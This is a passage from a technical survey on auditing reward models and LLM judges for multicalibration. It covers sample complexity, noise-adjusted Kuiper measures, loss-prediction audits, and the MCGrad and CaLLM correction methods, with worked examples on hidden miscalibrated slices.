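The ordinary error is a sum of absolute values, which the learner can't maximize. It can maximize a sum without absolute values, so the auditor has to decide in advance whether to look for overprediction or underprediction at each level. In the drug-dose example with randomly ordered responses, the model overpredicted at one level and underpredicted by the same amount at the other. If the learner looks for overprediction at both levels, the two errors cancel, and it finds them only if the auditor flips the sign at one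 level. There are four sign patterns to try with two levels, and 2ᵐ with m levels.

Okoroafor shows that, in general, no cleverer method can avoid trying every sign pattern. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the hard problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node becomes a prediction level and each link becomes three inputs, so choosing a sign for every level amounts to choosing a group for every node. Even approximating the largest cut to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard, so approximating the ordinary error to within some constant factor is also NP-hard, including for classes whose learner runs in linear time. An auditor can get a rough estimate with little computation by trying fewer than 4m well-chosen sign patterns, where m is the number of levels. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is too low by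 at most a factor of √m, which is about 3.2 for ten levels.

For reward models, this obstacle is manageable if the prediction levels are coarse. When the higher-scored response comes first, every prediction lies between 0.5 and 1, so five levels of width 0.1 cover the range and have only 32 sign patterns. With 50 levels, there are about 10¹⁵ patterns, and the computation becomes prohibitive.

Okoroafor also gives an algorithm that trains a multicalibrated predictor with a polynomial number of calls to the learner, even for classes where measuring the error is NP-hard. Training is easier because the algorithm chooses the predictions. It can reduce the error on those fewer than 4m sign patterns until the true error would be acceptable even if it were √m times larger than that. Someone measuring a finished model can't change its predictions, and can only place its error within a range whose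 ends differ by a factor of √m. So a developer may find it easier to fit new, multicalibrated probabilities on top of a reward model than to measure the error of the old ones.

The swap error gets around the problem because it is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error guarantees a low ordinary error. A low ordinary error doesn't guarantee a low swap error, which can be up to m times larger. In one of Okoroafor's examples, the model makes ten different predictions, each for two equally common inputs. Each prediction is 0.25 too high for one input and 0.25 too low for the other, and each group in the class exposes this fault for only one of the ten predictions. The swap error is 0.25 and the ordinary error is 0.025. The swap error seems more informative for an auditor looking for hidden failures, because all ten faults are real and the ordinary error counts only the worst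 of them.

### How many labels a guarantee takes

Human labels often cost more than computation. Two papers from 2026 establish how the number of labels needed grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. Calibration over the whole population takes about 1/ε² labels, because a model that always predicts the average outcome is calibrated, and estimating that average to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that calibration within each of a finite collection of groups can be achieved with about 1/ε³ labels, and that the worst case requires about that many. In the hard cases, the groups force a predictor to distinguish about 1/ε levels, each of which needs its own 1/ε² labels. Such cases arise even when the number of groups grows only slowly as ε shrinks. If the number of groups stays fixed, about 1/ε² labels are enough, though the constant factor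 can double with each extra group.

This improves on the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, whose guarantee needs about 1/ε⁷ labels when converted to the same measure of error. At ε = 0.1, that is ten million labels instead of a thousand.

The usual measure of an infinite class's complexity is its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the groups in the class can split in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen splits, so d is 3. For halfspaces in an embedding with k coordinates, d is k + 1, so an auditor who compresses the embedding from 1,000 coordinates to 20 before searching it reduces d from 1,001 to 21. Okoroafor proves that about d/ε³ labels are enough for an algorithm that accesses the class only through a learner.

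| Permitted error ε | Overall calibration, 1/ε² | Finite class, 1/ε³ | Learner, d = 20 | Learner, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 160,000 | 8 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 20 million | 1 billion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how fast the requirement grows but not how many labels an audit will need. Some of the labels are needed only because the audit uses a learner. An algorithm that can list a finite set of groups approximating the class needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels, or 408,000 instead of 8 million for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. Okoroafor proves that no method limited to a polynomial number of learner calls can avoid the extra labels when d is at least about 1/ε and at most polynomial in 1/ε. Listing the groups is rarely possible for large d, so the auditor needs either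 more labels or more computation.

The 300-pair slice contributes only 0.0105 to the error, so a guarantee strong enough to rule it out needs an ε of about 0.01. That takes about a million labels, even for a finite class. At the same rate, the 10,000 labels in the example correspond to an ε of 0.046, more than four times too large. With 10,000 labels, an error of 35 points on 300 pairs is still obvious to anyone who looks at the right 300 pairs. The million labels are needed to guarantee that no group in the class has such an error, whatever the data look like.

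Measuring a finished model's ordinary error takes about (d + m)/ε² labels, and measuring its swap error takes about md/ε². With m = 5 levels, d = 20 and ε = 0.01, these come to 250,000 and one million labels. The ordinary error needs fewer labels but is hard to compute, while the swap error is easy to compute.

These rates apply when there are two possible outcomes. Some reward models and judges choose among k responses, and an auditor might want to know whether the whole list of k probabilities is calibrated. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that telling a perfectly calibrated predictor from one a fixed distance from calibration takes a number of samples exponential in k, even without groups, which is a good reason to audit pairs of responses instead.

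### The worst of a thousand groups

Auditors rarely have enough labels for a guarantee over the whole class of groups, so they search with the labels they have and look at the worst groups. But the worst group they find will look bad even when the reward model has no real problem with it.

The standard error of the agreement rate in a group of 300 pairs is at most √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points. If an auditor picked one group in advance and found agreement 9 points below the model's average confidence, that would be strong evidence of a fault. But if the auditor checks 1,000 independent groups of this size, and the model is perfectly calibrated on all of them, the worst group will still fall short by about 9 points (3.2 standard errors) on average. With a million groups, the average shortfall of the worst group would be 14 points.

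Real groups overlap, which reduces this effect somewhat. A test set of 10,000 pairs can hold only 33 separate groups of 300, so 1,000 groups of that size must share many pairs and will tend to deviate together. The worst of them will usually be less extreme than the worst of 1,000 independent groups, but the difference is hard to estimate without simulating the search.

The slice with the 35-point error would be easy to find in such a search, but a 5-point error would be indistinguishable from noise. Each group needs about 1,050 pairs to bring the largest chance deviation among 1,000 groups down to 5 points. A slice with 3% of the data has that many only if the test set has 35,000 pairs, and even then a real 5-point error would be no larger than the largest chance deviation.

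Small groups make the problem worse. Among 1,000 groups of 30 pairs each, the worst estimate of a group's error rate will be off by about 30 percentage points by chance. If an auditor ranks groups by their raw error rates, the top of the list will therefore consist mostly of small groups whose measured error rates are high by chance.

### Error measures that allow for noise

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that discounts small groups. For each group, it works as follows:

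1. Sort the members by predicted probability, from lowest to highest.
2. Add up their residuals in that order, dividing by the size of the group.
3. Take the difference between the highest and lowest points that the running total reaches, starting from zero. This is the Kuiper statistic, D.
4. Divide D by σ, the standard deviation that the final total would have if the model were perfectly calibrated. For a group of n members, σ is √(Σ p(1 − p))/n.

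The overall measure is the largest D/σ among the groups, multiplied by the σ of the whole population to put it on the same scale as an ordinary calibration error.

The Kuiper statistic doesn't require dividing predictions into levels, and errors at different levels don't cancel out in it. In the drug-dose example with randomly ordered responses, the running total rises to 0.125 over the low predictions and returns to zero over the high ones. D is therefore 0.125, although the average residual is zero.

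Guy and colleagues tested the measure on tabular data, not on reward models. They generated up to 1,000 groups by picking a feature at random, splitting the data at its median, keeping one side at random and repeating until fewer than ten members would remain. In a survey of 134,094 Californian households, they predicted whether each household had a tablet computer, then recalibrated the predictions with isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve from predictions to outcomes. The test error fell from 24.9% to 24.3%, and their measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017. The largest raw D among the groups rose from 0.41 to 0.53, which would suggest that the repair had done harm. In the groups that produced those two values, chance alone would have given about 0.20 and 0.19. They call this unadjusted maximum "completely useless", and they found the same pattern when they compared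 72 combinations of models, repairs and datasets.

Searching many groups raises the largest D/σ by chance, even though D is already divided by the noise. In a smaller sample of 10,680 households, the largest D/σ was 7.2 before recalibration and 4.5 after. By the standard formula for the range of a random walk, the largest D/σ among 1,000 independent, perfectly calibrated groups would average about 3.8. The value of 7.2 is therefore clearly evidence of a fault, but any search of that size would produce much of the 4.5.

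The discount can also hide a slice. If the predictions are about equally spread everywhere, a slice with 3% of the data gets a weight of √0.03, or 0.17, so its error of 0.35 counts as only 0.06. If the reward model is also overconfident by 7 points overall, the full population counts as 0.07 and becomes the worst group, and the slice doesn't appear in the result. Guy and colleagues intend this, because they expect people to fix large faults before small ones. An auditor looking for hidden slices should therefore recalibrate the model overall before using the measure, or read the whole ranking, not just the top entry.

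Another approach is to measure how much the predictions would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, argue that a good measure should capture this amount and that an auditor should be able to estimate it from a finite sample. They examine two natural candidates. One is the largest distance from calibration on any single group, with each group considered separately. The other is the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated on all the groups at once. These can differ because the changes that repair two overlapping groups may conflict. They show that each candidate fails one of the two requirements, and they construct two equivalent measures that satisfy both. One is a smoothed version of the distance, and the other also requires calibration on the intersections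 of groups, such as medical questions with long answers. This work is theoretical and gives auditors a better quantity to estimate, but it doesn't yet provide a tool for audits.

A single number may be the wrong output for an audit. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) distinguishes flagging a group, which requires evidence that its error exceeds a tolerance, from certifying it, which requires evidence that its error is within a tolerance at every level. Many groups will be neither flagged nor certified. If a group of 300 pairs shows no error, with a standard error of up to 2.9 points, the 95% interval extends almost 6 points in each direction. The auditor then can't certify the group to within 5 points, even if it is the only one tested. Splitting the group into five levels of 60 pairs widens the interval at each level to almost 13 points in each direction. If the audit report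 lists only flagged groups, readers may assume the rest are fine, which the data often can't support.

### Checking on pairs that the search has not seen

Adjusting for the number of groups works when the auditor can count them. A learner that searches an embedding considers infinitely many groups, and it is easy to underestimate how well it can fit noise. Suppose an auditor labels 10,000 pairs by coin toss, then uses least-squares regression to predict the labels from 1,000 embedding coordinates. The fitted model will get about 63% of the labels right on those pairs, but only 50% on new ones. The 63% is higher than the 53.9% accuracy of a perfect description of the real slice, yet it reflects only noise.

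The remedy is to search for groups on one part of the data and measure their error on another. Each group the search returns is then a fixed rule, so its measured error on unseen pairs has the ordinary standard error, however many groups the search considered. If the auditor carries forward 20 groups, the correction for multiple tests covers only those 20. The reward model also must not have trained on the pairs used for measurement, because its residuals on its own training data would be too small. Guy and colleagues computed their measure on a quarter of the data that they had kept out of training. However, they took the maximum over groups on that same quarter, so the worst group's error would still need to be confirmed on further data.

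Holding out data leaves few pairs for testing a small slice. If the auditor splits the 10,000 pairs in half, each half has about 150 pairs from the slice, and the standard error there rises to as much as 4.1 points. That is precise enough to detect an error of 35 points but marginal for one of 10 points. In the second case, the auditor would do better to collect new labels inside the suspected slice. A few hundred labels there can answer a question that would take tens of thousands of labels spread over all prompts. The held-out pairs also become less useful if the auditor looks at the results, adjusts the search and tests again on the same pairs, because they are no longer independent of the search.

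## Auditing by training a second model to predict the errors

An auditor can train a second model to predict where the reward model will do badly, without searching a list of groups. In the simplest version, the second model predicts the loss on each pair and the auditor inspects the pairs with the highest predictions, but loss is also high wherever people disagree. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, solve this by comparing the predicted loss with the loss implied by the first model's probabilities. They prove that a second model can predict the loss better than this baseline only if the first model violates multicalibration, so any good regression library can serve as an auditing tool. The theorem covers every model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, but their experiments used bank data, not reward models.

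### The loss that a model's probabilities imply

The squared loss on a pair is (y − p)², where y is the label and p is the model's probability that the first response wins. If labels followed the model's probabilities, the average loss at prediction p would be p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues call this the self-entropy predictor, and computing it requires no labels.

The real average depends on p*, the true rate at which people choose the first response. The loss is (1 − p)² when the first response wins and p² when it loses, so the expected loss is

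p*(1 − p)² + (1 − p*)p² = p(1 − p) + (p* − p)(1 − 2p)

The first term on the right is the self-entropy baseline, and the second is the excess loss, which is zero when p = p*. If the model predicts 0.9 and the true rate is 0.6, the baseline is 0.09 and the excess is (−0.3) × (−0.8) = 0.24, for an expected loss of 0.33.

| Prediction p | True rate p* | Baseline | Expected loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
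| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

In the last row, people disagree and the model's probability is exactly right. Ranking by raw loss still puts that row above the second, where the model is overconfident by 15 points. Ranking by excess loss correctly puts the second row higher. Excess loss also needs only one label per pair, because a regression averages over similar pairs.

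Another advantage of the excess loss for preference data is that randomly ordering the two responses doesn't hide errors on groups of prompts. Swapping the responses flips the sign of both p* − p and 1 − 2p, so their product stays the same. In the drug-dose example, where the model was 80% confident and people agreed 55% of the time, the baseline is 0.16 and the expected loss is 0.31 in either order.

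### Why beating the baseline amounts to an audit

Gollakota and colleagues define the advantage of a loss predictor as the baseline's mean squared error in predicting the loss, minus the loss predictor's own. Let e = (y − p)(1 − 2p) be the observed loss minus the baseline, and let δ be the loss predictor's output minus the baseline. Then

advantage = E[e²] − E[(e − δ)²] = 2E[δ · e] − E[δ²]

Since E[δ²] can't be negative, E[δ · e] must be at least half the advantage. Because e has the residual y − p as a factor, the function δ · (1 − 2p) is correlated with the model's residuals. This correlation is a multicalibration violation in which each pair has a weight instead of yes-or-no membership in a group. A developer can use the weights to locate the violation and patch the probabilities.

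The converse also holds. Suppose an auditor has found a violation, meaning a function δ with values between −1 and 1 for which E[δ · e] = β > 0. Adding all of δ to the baseline might overshoot. Adding βδ instead gives an advantage of 2β² − β²E[δ²], which is at least β². Together, the two directions give the theorem for a class F of loss predictors:

½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in F′)

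The error is measured over the weight functions built from F as just described, and F′ extends F with mixtures of the baseline and members of F. Loss prediction is therefore about as hard as auditing, and the earlier hardness results apply to it.

Because of the square root, the theorem is much more useful for proving a fault than for ruling one out. An advantage of only 0.001 is compatible with a violation of 0.032. In the 300-pair slice, with 75% confidence and 40% agreement, the excess loss is 0.175. Even a perfect description of that slice gains only 0.03 × 0.175², or about 0.0009, averaged over the whole test set.

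### What the second model can see

The violations a loss predictor can find depend on its inputs. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

1. With the prediction alone, it can find only errors in overall calibration.
2. With the input features as well, it can find multicalibration violations on groups defined by those features.
3. With a representation of the input as well, it can find violations on groups defined by that representation.

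The representation may be internal, such as the last hidden layer of the reward model, or external, such as an embedding from another model. A sufficiently powerful loss predictor could compute everything in an internal representation from the input, so providing one mainly saves computation. An external source can add information. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays but also has its patients' medical histories. For a reward model that scores code, the result of running the code would be such a source.

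Some neural networks have a second output that predicts their own loss. This output may be useful during training, but the theorem implies that if it still has a large advantage at the end of training, the main predictions could be better.

### The blind spot at 0.5

When p = 0.5, the squared loss is 0.25 whichever response wins, so no loss predictor can improve on the baseline. A reward model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would therefore pass this audit. Errors in p also have little effect on the expected loss when p is near 0.5. An error of 0.3 changes the expected loss by 0.24 when p = 0.9 but by only 0.06 when p = 0.6. The audit is good at finding confident mistakes but poor at finding distinctions that matter to people and barely affect the scores.

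Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots. Each should be strictly proper, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. The logarithmic loss used to train reward models won't help, because its blind spot is also at 0.5. Adding 0.4 to the squared loss whenever the first response wins does help, because it moves the blind spot to 0.7. The best prediction stays the same, since the extra 0.4 doesn't depend on the prediction.

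Suppose a reward model gives equal scores to both responses to each drug question, while people choose the response with a safety warning 90% of the time. Under the modified loss, the baseline is 0.45. The expected loss is 0.61 if the warning is in the first response and 0.29 if it is in the second. When the responses are in random order, these differences from the baseline cancel out, so the loss predictor needs a directional feature such as "the first response has the warning".

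Another option is to train the second model to predict whether the label will disagree with the reward model's choice. The baseline disagreement rate is one minus the reward model's confidence, and the excess over that baseline is the confidence minus the rate of agreement. Errors made at 0.55 confidence count as much as errors made at 0.95, and this method misses only exact ties.

### Tests on bank customers and images

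Gollakota and colleagues tested the correspondence on two tabular datasets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss predictor (decision trees, boosted trees, support vector regression and neural networks). Each loss predictor received the input features and the base model's prediction. They measured multicalibration error as the largest calibration error across 13 subgroups in the credit data and 15 in the marketing data, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender.

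The loss predictors had larger advantages when the base model had larger multicalibration errors. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, the advantage was also larger on the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. The paper presents these results as scatter plots, without correlation coefficients.

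The results fit the theorem, but they don't show that loss prediction finds hidden groups. The subgroups came from a predefined list, and the base models with large errors were poorly calibrated overall. A loss predictor could have gained much of its advantage from the base model's prediction alone.

Image classifiers provide stronger evidence that the input matters. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trained a standard image network on 80% of a training set, then used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from 512 of its internal features. The small network's advantage barely changed during training on CIFAR-10, an easy dataset with ten classes. It grew substantially on CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, even with temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction for overconfidence. This suggests that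 the small network was using information about the images, not just correcting overall confidence. With an ensemble of five networks, the advantage stayed nearly flat on all three datasets. However, they plotted only the change in advantage since the first pass through the training data, so a flat line doesn't prove that no predictable errors remained.

### The nearest tests on preference data

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure on LLM judges. They fitted a linear regression, or probe, to predict from a judge's hidden states whether its verdict is right. Part of the training data came from a collection of 10,200 pairs with human preferences. On held-out pairs from that collection, the probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an expected calibration error of 0.047, compared with 0.121 for the confidence the judge stated in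 words. For a Qwen judge, the figures were 0.077 and 0.194, but a majority vote over ten sampled verdicts did slightly better than the probe, at 0.065.

The probes did worse on RewardBench, which wasn't in their training data. The judges were more accurate there, and the probes underestimated that accuracy. For all six judges in the main comparison, the probe had a higher calibration error than the judge's stated confidence. An auditor should therefore train the second model on the kind of data being audited.

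A probe can also be well calibrated and still fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs with one correct response, the probe ranked a right verdict above a wrong one between 52% and 71% of the time for seven judges, where guessing gives 50%. Radharapu and colleagues didn't measure the advantage over the self-entropy baseline or look for groups of errors.

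A second model can also predict the human label directly. If its probability q has a lower squared error than the reward model's p, the same algebra shows that q − p is correlated with the residuals, which is again a multicalibration violation. This method has no blind spot at 0.5. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes of this kind on 50 judges, but measured accuracy rather than squared error. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time and the probes 84.6%. Much of the gain came from superficial cues, since always choosing the shorter answer scored 79.9%. After removing the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%.

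The probes gained less on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where they did little or no better than averaging the judge's verdicts over both response orders. When Mukherjee and Sitaram tested the probe on a benchmark left out of training, it beat the judge's verdict on only one of eight benchmarks. In scalar reward models, they found that the best middle layer had a correlation of 0.36 with the human labels, compared with 0.06 for the final score. Some reward models therefore seem to contain information about their own errors that their scores don't reflect.

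Uncertainty estimates are a related but weaker tool. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) reports that sending a preference model's most uncertain pairs to a strong LLM judge improved accuracy more than sending random pairs did. But uncertainty estimates aren't fitted to the model's observed errors, so they can be low on a slice where the model is confidently wrong.

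### Running the audit on a reward model

No published study appears to have run the full audit on a scalar reward model. Applying the theorem to one would involve these steps:

1. Collect labelled pairs that the reward model didn't train on, and set half aside for measurement.
2. Put the higher-scored response first and convert the score difference into a probability p. Correct the overall calibration using the fitting half, so that the second model can't gain an advantage merely by learning that the reward model is overconfident everywhere.
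3. For each pair, compute the observed excess loss, (y − p)(1 − 2p).
4. Fit a regression that predicts this excess from p, an embedding of the prompt and responses, and the reward model's last hidden layer.
5. On the measurement half, multiply the predicted excess by the observed excess for each pair and test whether the average product is above zero. Then compare confidence with human agreement among the pairs with the highest predicted excess.

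The average product in step 5 is a better test than the advantage. In the running example, a perfect loss predictor has an advantage of 0.0009, which is about four standard errors on 5,000 measurement pairs. A real predictor will also make small errors on the other 97% of pairs. Errors of typically 0.03 would raise E[δ²] enough to cancel nearly all the advantage. They would leave E[δ · e] about the same, so the average product would still be more than five standard errors above zero, assuming the reward model is calibrated at 82% confidence outside the slice. An auditor who looked only at the advantage could miss a slice that the regression had found.

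The audit takes little compute because it needs only one regression and one pass through the reward model for each pair. It predicts the excess loss for each pair, which is enough to send risky pairs to human reviewers but doesn't give the auditor a describable group. The pairs with the highest predictions might include drug questions, text in a particular dialect and answers with long lists, all failing for different reasons and needing different fixes. A decision tree would return explicit rules, but a developer couldn't work out what to fix from a rule such as "embedding coordinate 412 is above 0.3". Finding what the high-scoring pairs have in common takes a further step, such as clustering them.

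## Multicalibrating language-model judges without naming the groups

A model that predicts where a judge goes wrong can also correct it. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a multicalibration algorithm that needs a set of features but no list of groups. In October 2026, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applied the algorithm to LLM judges and measured the results against human preferences and benchmark labels. The judges' errors fell substantially, although much of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence across all pairs. No experiment in the paper used a trained reward model.

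### How MCGrad finds miscalibrated groups

The original multicalibration algorithm checks every group at every prediction level. MCGrad replaces that search with gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left. It works on log-odds, a scale on which a probability of 0.5 is zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Add the current prediction to the features.
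2. Fit boosted trees to the labels, starting from the current log-odds. Each tree adds a correction.
3. Multiply the new log-odds by whatever constant gives the lowest loss, which is usually close to 1.
4. Measure the loss on separate validation data. If it has risen, discard the round and stop.

MCGrad then refits the chosen number of rounds on all the data.

The first step makes this multicalibration. Because the prediction is a feature, a tree can split on "the prediction is above 0.7" and then on "feature 12 is above 0.3". The resulting leaf is a group crossed with a prediction level, which is the kind of cell that the original algorithm patches. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, proved that boosting gives only multiaccuracy if the learner can shift predictions on a group but can't restrict the shift to one range of predictions.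 If the learner can do both, the final predictions are multicalibrated after they are rounded into bins.

One round is rarely enough. The trees may correct a pair's prediction from 0.80 to 0.65 because of errors at the 0.80 level, but the 0.65 level may have errors of its own. When Tax and colleagues limited MCGrad to one round, the group error more than doubled on six of their 11 tabular datasets. Some datasets needed more than 20 rounds.

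On those datasets, MCGrad reduced the worst group error of a logistic regression by an average of 56%, measured over a large set of automatically generated groups. The original algorithm reduced it by 1.4%. On short lists of groups that researchers had named, MCGrad reduced it by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%, even though only the original algorithm received the lists. Some of MCGrad's advantage may come from boosted trees predicting better than logistic regression. But Tax and colleagues also tested MCGrad at Meta on 27 production models that already used boosted trees and a standard calibration method. It did better in 24 of the live comparisons, judged by each product's own performance metric rather than by group errors.

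The theory is less reassuring about small groups. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that the smallest training-set error reached in T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, provided each round fits well. The error bound for new data shrinks only as the inverse sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. This bound also assumes that the learner's output changes smoothly with the prediction, which isn't true of ordinary decision trees.

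By default, MCGrad requires at least 160 examples in each leaf. If an auditor trained it on 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the running example, about 240 would come from the 300-pair slice. A tree could isolate the slice but couldn't divide it further by confidence. With 5,000 training pairs, the slice would supply only about 150, too few for a leaf of its own.

### From text to features

Preference pairs are just text, so they don't come with features, such as a loan applicant's age or income, that could define groups. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, where they estimated the probability that a language model's answer was correct. They formed groups by clustering embeddings of the prompts and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, which they called self-annotation. Self-annotation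 gives groups that people can understand, but somebody has to think of the questions.

CaLLM, the method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, skips the grouping step and gives MCGrad a numerical description of each pair:

1. Ask the judge once how confident it is that the first response is better.
2. Compute an embedding of each response and subtract the second from the first.
3. Reduce the difference to 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
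4. Train MCGrad on these numbers, the judge's confidence and the human labels.
5. For a new pair, compute the same inputs and output the corrected probability.

The subtraction removes much of what the two responses have in common and keeps how they differ. This works well for finding biases towards length or style, but less well for finding groups of prompts. Two answers about drug doses share their topic, so the subtraction may remove the information that identifies it. An auditor looking for hidden groups of prompts should therefore add an embedding of the prompt. The dimension reduction could also hide small slices, because the directions in which responses vary most may not be those in which the judge makes mistakes. A feature that matters in only 3% of pairs could easily disappear at this step.

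### Defining position, length and family groups

To measure specific biases, CaLLM needs groups that compare the two responses. For length, it uses the order in which the judge saw them, giving groups such as "the first response is longer". It does the same for family bias, a judge's tendency to favour responses from its own family of models.

Position needs a different rule. Every pair has a first and a second response, so "the first response" doesn't define a subset of pairs. CaLLM sorts the two responses alphabetically by the name of the model that wrote each one, calls them A and B, and groups pairs by whether A appeared first or second. The sorting rule must not depend on the label or the judge's score. Otherwise, correcting the score could move pairs from one group to another, and the errors before and after the correction would be measured on different sets of pairs.

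### What an incomplete representation can protect

The groups an auditor cares about depend on the full text, but MCGrad sees only a few numbers. The main theorem in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* limits how much bias can remain in a group g within a band of confidence I, such as 0.7 to 0.8:

|average residual in g and I| ≤ [α·τ + P(I)·(λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and I)

Here P(I) is the share of all pairs in the band, and P(g and I) is the share in both the band and the group. The other terms are:

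| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α·τ | Error that multicalibration still permits on h, a stand-in for the group that MCGrad can compute |
| λ | Typical size of the judge's error that the representation doesn't reveal |
| φ | Typical size of the part of group membership that the representation doesn't reveal |
| ψ | Typical gap between h and the part of membership that the representation does reveal |
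| χ | Limit on the systematic error that remains visible in the representation after multicalibration |

The proof splits the judge's error into a visible part, which is its average over pairs with the same representation, and a hidden remainder. It splits group membership in the same way. Hidden remainders average to zero among pairs with the same representation, so the product of a hidden part and a visible part also averages to zero. The remaining terms, visible times visible and hidden times hidden, give the two products in the formula.

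Because the terms are products, a group is protected if the representation captures either who belongs to it or where the judge errs. Suppose a judge underrates responses in one dialect only because they tend to be short. If the representation captures length, MCGrad can correct the error without identifying the dialect. MCGrad can also correct the group's average error if the representation captures the dialect but not which responses the judge scored wrongly.

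The protection weakens quickly as groups get smaller. If the representation reveals nothing about membership and the group makes up a share m of the band, the hidden term becomes λ√((1 − m)/m). This is λ for a group containing half the pairs and 5.7λ for one containing 3%. If the only hidden error is 0.35 on a 3% slice, λ is just 0.06, but the bound allows an error of 0.34 on the slice, so a small typical error can accompany a serious hidden fault. An auditor can't calculate λ from ordinary labels because it depends on information missing from the representation.

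An earlier paper, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025), bounds a group's error using quantities that an auditor can measure. It covers the case where one dataset has the labels and another has the sensitive attributes. A proxy trained on the second dataset guesses who belongs to each group. If the proxy is wrong on a share ε of cases, the group's error, weighted by its size, exceeds the proxy group's by at most the smaller of ε and √(MSE · ε), where MSE is the predictor's mean squared error. Preference labels are noisy, so the MSE is usually larger than ε and the limit is ε, the same allowance as in the earlier bound for a slice that nearly coincides with a searched group. The limit doesn't depend on whether the model makes mistakes on the pairs the proxy misclassifies, and somebody still has to name the groups to train the proxies.

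If the representation reveals neither the group nor the predictor's errors on it, no amount of data helps. The CaLLM paper proves this with a predictor that always outputs 0.5 and a representation that is identical for every pair. For example, people might choose the first response 90% of the time in a group with 20% of the pairs and 40% of the time elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 40 points in the group. The search finds nothing to correct because the representation doesn't distinguish the pairs. Adding group membership as a feature removes both products from the bound and leaves only the error that multicalibration permits.

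### The experiments on judges

The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as both the judge and the embedding model. They covered five datasets: PKU (73,900 pairs), a collection from Chatbot Arena (53,800), PPE (10,200), RewardBench (about 3,000) and MT-Bench (709). The labels are human preferences except on RewardBench, where people verified which response was correct. The experiments evaluated CaLLM with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all pairs from the same prompt in the same fold.

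The paper measures error with the noise-adjusted Kuiper statistic described earlier and takes the worst group for each type of bias. The comparison methods target particular biases, for example by averaging the judge's confidence over both response orders or by removing the effect of length. Several of them use no human labels to fit their corrections, so they solve a harder problem than CaLLM does. An appendix makes a fairer comparison with Platt scaling, which uses the same labels to rescale and shift every prediction's log-odds in the same way, without looking for groups. Its results work out to the medians in the second row:

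| Median reduction in error | Position | Length | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaLLM | 64% | 60% | 46% |
| Platt scaling | 57% | 21% | 37% |
| Best result from the bias-specific methods | 36% | 22% | 31% |

Most of the improvement on position doesn't require a search for groups. A judge that favours the first response does so across the whole dataset, so a single shift can correct much of the bias. Length bias pushes predictions up when the first response is longer and down when it is shorter, so no single shift can remove it. On PKU, the length error was 22.5 points before correction, 18.6 after Platt scaling and 5.6 after CaLLM. CaLLM didn't receive the length groups, so this is good evidence that it can find a bias without being told what to look for.

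The clustering method of Detommaso and colleagues did much worse on length. The better of two algorithms that used it had an error of 16.9 points on PKU. Clusters of similar texts probably don't separate pairs where the first response is longer from pairs where the second is.

After correction, the paper reports no strong evidence of miscalibration (a p-value below about 0.00001) in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Five had already passed this test before correction. Passing depends heavily on the amount of data. All three MT-Bench results pass with remaining errors of 12 to 13 points, because each test fold has only about 140 pairs. The two failures are length bias on PKU and Chatbot Arena, the largest datasets, where the remaining errors are only about 5 points.

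CaLLM improved further when it received the position, length and family groups as features, and all 14 combinations passed. The length error on PKU fell from 5.6 to 2.8 points, and the position error on Chatbot Arena fell from 3.7 to 2.5. Known biases are therefore worth listing even in an audit meant to find unknown ones.

### Unnamed groups and group recovery

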